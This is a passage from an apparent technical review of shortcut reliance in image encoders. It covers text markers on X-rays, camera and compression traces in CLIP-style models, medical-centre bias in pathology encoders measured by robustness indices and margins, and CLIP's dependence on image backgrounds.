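The objection is strongest for the chest X-rays. White letters on a dark background are very conspicuous, and no experiment altered them to test whether PubMedCLIP's embeddings or the SVM's diagnoses depend on them. There was also no second encoder for comparison, so one cannot argue, as with the trucks, that the explanations highlighted the same text for one model but not for another.

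One detail in the SVM's heatmaps does favour the original interpretation. Annotations in the upper right corner counted against COVID-19, while other annotations counted in favour of it. Conspicuousness could explain why both were highlighted, but not, by itself, why their signs were opposite and matched the images' sources. DeGrave and colleagues also showed, by swapping markers, that letters on X-rays can change a diagnosis, though in a different network.

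Inverting the colour code allows a check that takes less work than erasing the text and needs no new images. A programmer can convert a trained network to inverted colours without retraining it, by reversing the signs of the first layer's weights and adjusting that layer's constants and padding. The converted network gives every X-ray the same embedding as before, so BiLRP should link the same regions. If the lines between the letters faded, they would have come at least partly from the way the software codes white.

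## Do other studies find the same reliance in other encoders?

The Berlin group tested ResNet-50 encoders from before 2024, which are small by current standards. Other groups have since found that larger and newer encoders also match images by irrelevant features, such as the type of camera, the JPEG compression or the hospital that supplied a tissue sample. Most of this work doesn't use heatmaps, so the doubts about LRP don't affect it. Most of these features differ from the ones BiLRP exposed, although experiments that switched off attention heads showed that much larger versions of CLIP still respond to text.

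### Traces of the camera

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested whether the embeddings of 47 encoders record how a picture was taken and processed, details that people usually can't see. They used the encoders without further training. Some had learned from ImageNet labels, others from images alone (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3), and others from image-text pairs (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP).

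To test the effect of processing, the team randomly recompressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet pictures, then trained a linear classifier to tell from the embedding what they had done. The best image-text encoders were right more than 80% of the time on all three. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression and 33% for the other two. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst. Supervised encoders varied, and the ConvNeXt ones came close to the image-text group.

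People photograph different things with a phone than with a large camera, so testing for camera type needed more care. The team collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and covered the central 90% of each picture, which left the encoders almost unable to recognise objects. A classifier using most image-text encoders could still tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time from the remaining border, compared with 50% for guessing. SigLIP was an exception.

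An encoder can hold this information without it affecting anything else. To test whether it had an effect, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, while controlling which training pictures had the same compression as the test picture. Compression changed accuracy most, followed by sharpening and resizing. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least.

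An ordinary robustness test can miss this problem. Suppose a training picture of the right dog breed has a similarity of 0.60 to the test picture, one of the wrong breed has 0.55, and equal compression adds 0.08:

| Training pictures with the same compression as the test picture | Right breed | Wrong breed | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.63 | Right |
| None | 0.60 | 0.55 | Right |
| Only the right breed | 0.68 | 0.55 | Right |
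| Only the wrong breed | 0.60 | 0.63 | Wrong |

Robustness tests usually compare the first two rows, where nothing goes wrong because both breeds gain or lose the same amount. Similarly, changing the compression of all training pictures, or assigning it at random, typically lowered the real encoders' accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell more when compression was associated with the wrong class, an extreme arrangement that the team created on purpose.

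For retrieval, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture, the encoder had to find the matching picture from the other type of camera. Every encoder did worse when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. The drop was largest for the image-text encoders, and one that was nearly perfect in the easier setting could fall below 85%. Because the matching pictures show the same scene, this is good evidence that the camera itself affects similarity.

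As in the Berlin study, the encoders trained on captions were the most easily distracted. But the self-supervised encoders were less sensitive than many supervised ones, so learning without labels does not make an encoder worse in general. This is consistent with the fish results, because the colour distortion and blur in self-supervised training disturb fine pixel patterns but leave an angler easy to recognise.

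### Does the reliance come from the data?

Ramos and colleagues suspected that the image-text encoders were sensitive because their training lacked such strong distortions. They trained an image-text encoder with and without the distortions, and found that the distortions reduced the camera and processing information in the embeddings. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, part of the same team (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cause in the training data and pointed out that photos with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos with captions about plots of land. A network that has to predict the caption can use traces of the lens as a clue.

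They measured such links with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. The value for class and JPEG settings was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and 0.067 in the larger version, which has about 21,000. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to metadata in all four architectures tested, but the two versions also differ in size and content.

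The controlled experiment is more convincing. Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed the pictures, varying how often a picture received the setting of its class. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version. When the settings were random, the embeddings revealed almost nothing about compression. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, the embeddings revealed more about compression and the encoder's classifications became more sensitive to it. With a strong link, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same link.

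Sensitivity to other features, such as resizing and camera make, also increased, although the team manipulated only compression. An encoder that learns to use one kind of fine detail apparently gets better at using others.

They repeated the experiment with CLIP's loss on three selections of 6.4 million captioned web images. The link between topic and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Camera type consistently interfered most with the encoder trained on the selection with the strongest link, and tended to interfere least with the one trained on the selection with the weakest.

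For CLIP at least, these results, like the earlier experiments on captions, count against Kauffmann and colleagues' view that the learning algorithm matters more than the data. Encoders with the same objective and network relied on camera traces to different degrees when trained on different data. Adding colour changes, blur and conversion to grey during training also made a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels much less sensitive to these traces. Whether an encoder uses a shortcut therefore depends both on how useful the shortcut is in the training data and on whether the training distortions destroy it.

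### Tissue images and medical centres

Pathology encoders turn small patches of microscope slides into embeddings. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so a patch contains signs of where it came from as well as of disease. The COVID-19 classifier had a similar problem because its X-rays looked different depending on their source.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch $i$ they took the $k = 50$ nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and defined the robustness index as

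$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_{ij} = y_i]}{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[c_{ij} = c_i]}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the cancer type of the patch and $c_i$ is its medical centre, while $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ are those of its $j$-th neighbour. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the equation in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a typical patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75.

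Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest of the ten at 0.74, below the older Phikon at 0.84. An index of 1 isn't a high standard, because an encoder that had learned nothing would also score about 1. Based on the slide counts in this collection, randomly chosen neighbours would share the cancer type about 21% of the time and the centre equally often. Still, an index below 1 means that the embeddings followed the centre more closely than the cancer type.

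de Jong and colleagues then examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, using only breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied both. When the classifier chose the wrong type, they checked where the neighbours responsible came from. If the centre had no influence, one in five would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The other encoders showed the same tendency to a lesser degree.

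This is similar to the garbage truck result, where the errors went to the class associated with the logo. But nobody edited these images, so patches from one centre might also look alike because its patients or tissue samples are alike. A nearest-neighbour classifier can't learn to ignore a feature, unlike the linear classifiers in the Berlin study. The team found that logistic regression, which is linear, failed more often on the patches where the centre had misled the nearest-neighbour classifier, but some of those patches may be hard to classify by any method.

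The study isn't wholly independent of the Berlin work, since it thanks the BIFOLD group for suggestions.

### Predicting which encoders will fail

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, asked whether one can tell from the embeddings alone how badly a later classifier will fall for a shortcut. They tested 20 patch encoders. For each patch they compared two average distances:

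$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{\text{centre}} - d_{\text{biology}}}{d_{\text{centre}} + d_{\text{biology}}}.$$

$d_{\text{biology}}$ is the distance from a patch to the five nearest patches with the same tissue label from another centre, and $d_{\text{centre}}$ is the distance to the five nearest with a different label from the same centre. If $d_{\text{biology}}$ is 0.2 and $d_{\text{centre}}$ is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.20. The margin is negative when the patches from the same centre are closer than those with the same label.

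On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node patches from two centres, the median margin ranged from 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH to −0.44 for Hibou-L. Even for Virchow2, 13% of the patches had a margin of zero or less. The encoders that appear in both studies came out in nearly the same order, although the tissue and centres were different:

| Encoder | Robustness index, de Jong and colleagues | Median margin, Grisi and colleagues | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
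|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.16 | 22% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.04 | 37% |
| UNI | 0.88 | −0.03 | 65% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | −0.20 | 91% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | −0.21 | 93% |

Grisi and colleagues next trained linear classifiers on the fixed embeddings. They varied the link between medical centre and tissue label in the training set from none (a Cramér's V of 0) to complete (a V of 1), without changing the number of training patches. For each encoder, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that the classifier lost, averaged over the range. For example, chance is 50% with two classes, so a drop from 90% to 80% loses 10 of the 40 percentage points above chance, or 25%.

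Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy. The table gives Spearman correlations between margin and how well the encoders kept their accuracy, where 1 means that both measures rank the encoders in the same order.

| Collection | Centres seen in training | Unseen centres |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (tumour or normal) | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| TCGA-4x4 (four cancer types) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Tolkach-ESCA (six oesophageal tissues) | 0.93 | 0.77 |

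The correlations are lower for unseen centres, where a classifier can also fail for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

This tests prediction more directly than a single before-and-after comparison. Only one of the four encoders in the truck test failed, so we can't tell from its drop in accuracy whether weaker reliance would have caused a smaller drop. Grisi and colleagues scored each of 20 encoders independently of the classifiers and measured the loss at several strengths of the shortcut. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.88 or more would arise by chance less than once in a million. That figure somewhat overstates the certainty, because several of the encoders, such as Virchow and Virchow2, are closely related.

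The margin and BiLRP both concern the similarity of embeddings, so the results also support the Berlin group's broader claim that a flaw in similarity carries over to downstream classifiers.

For Camelyon and TCGA-4x4, the margin was computed on the same patches used for the classifiers trained and tested on familiar centres, which may have made prediction easier. The Tolkach-ESCA comparison used different sets and still gave 0.93. However, a simpler measure, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at identifying the centre, ranked the encoders on Camelyon almost exactly as the margin did, with a correlation of −0.94. All these measures require the centre of every sample to be recorded, so they can't reveal a shortcut based on something nobody has recorded.

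The learning method alone doesn't determine how much an encoder relies on the centre, since Virchow2 and Hibou-L both learned with DINOv2's self-supervised method but ranked at opposite ends. Further training can also reduce the reliance. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained seven pathology encoders to match images of the same piece of tissue under different stains and scanners. It used a later robustness index that runs from 0 to 1, so the values aren't comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues. The index rose for all seven encoders, from 0.47 to 0.84 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.86 to 0.91 for Virchow2, while nearest-neighbour accuracy hardly changed. The study used this index to decide when to stop training, which favours a good result on it, but all seven encoders also improved on a separate set of 38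 classification tasks.

### Does CLIP rely on the background?

The Waterbirds test set shows cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, it was correct 99.1% of the time on land and 90.5% on water. Since the birds were the same, the background must have caused the difference.

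Evidence from natural photographs is harder to interpret. CounterAnimals contains photographs of 45 kinds of animals in common surroundings and in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP is less accurate on the uncommon set, and Zaigrajew and colleagues describe this as a sign that it partly relies on the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the background can't be the only reason for the gap.

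In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to measure the background's share of CLIP's errors. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, blocks CLIP's summary vector from using each group in turn, and records how far the match with the class name falls. Unlike LRP, this tests dependence by changing the calculation. They called an error background-driven if the important regions lay mostly outside the animal.

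CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures in CounterAnimals and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.3% of those on hard ones, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all pictures in each set. By this count, the background explains about a tenth of the difference in error rates. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was far more common.

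That count probably misses some errors. Suppose a picture of a water bird gives the right class 2 points for the bird and 3 for the water, while a similar land bird gets 2.5 points for the bird. The right class wins by 5 to 2.5 when there is water in the picture, but loses by 2 to 2.5 when the background is grass. CLIP makes this mistake because it relies on water, but the heatmap for the wrong answer highlights only the bird, since the picture contains no water.

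In the group's second experiment, the drop in accuracy again suggested more reliance on the background than the explanations did. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different surroundings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on average, though it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Yet their method attributed only 15.6% of the errors on the edited pictures to the background. The editing may also have damaged some objects, so the true effect of the background is probably between what the two figures suggest.

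They tested 18 versions of CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and newer or larger ones were not clearly better. On the edited backgrounds, between 14% and 36% of each model's errors were driven by the background. The share was 15.6% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 17.8% for the much larger ViT-bigG. ViT-bigG made fewer errors overall, so background-driven errors affected about 7% of pictures, compared with 7.5% for ViT-B/16. All four versions of SigLIP 2 had a higher share than the one version of SigLIP. Making the objects smaller raised the share for every model, to between 28% and 51%.

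### Pairwise explanations of newer encoders

Nobody appears to have published pairwise explanations that show spurious matches in DINOv2 or SigLIP, so the original findings have not been repeated with BiLRP on these models. Their transformer architecture need not prevent using BiLRP on them, because Vasileiou and Eberle have already adapted it to text transformers.

The closest evidence for SigLIP comes from *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses a method that breaks an encoder's internal activity into many separate features. The study found a feature in SigLIP that responds to the shape of a star and to the written word "star", or even to some of its letters. Other features appeared only in DINOv2, including ones for depth, perspective and corners. The star feature could raise SigLIP's similarity score for a picture of a star and a picture of a sign with the word "star". It is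 unknown whether the feature contributes much to the scores of real pairs, and the study did not test whether it causes errors.
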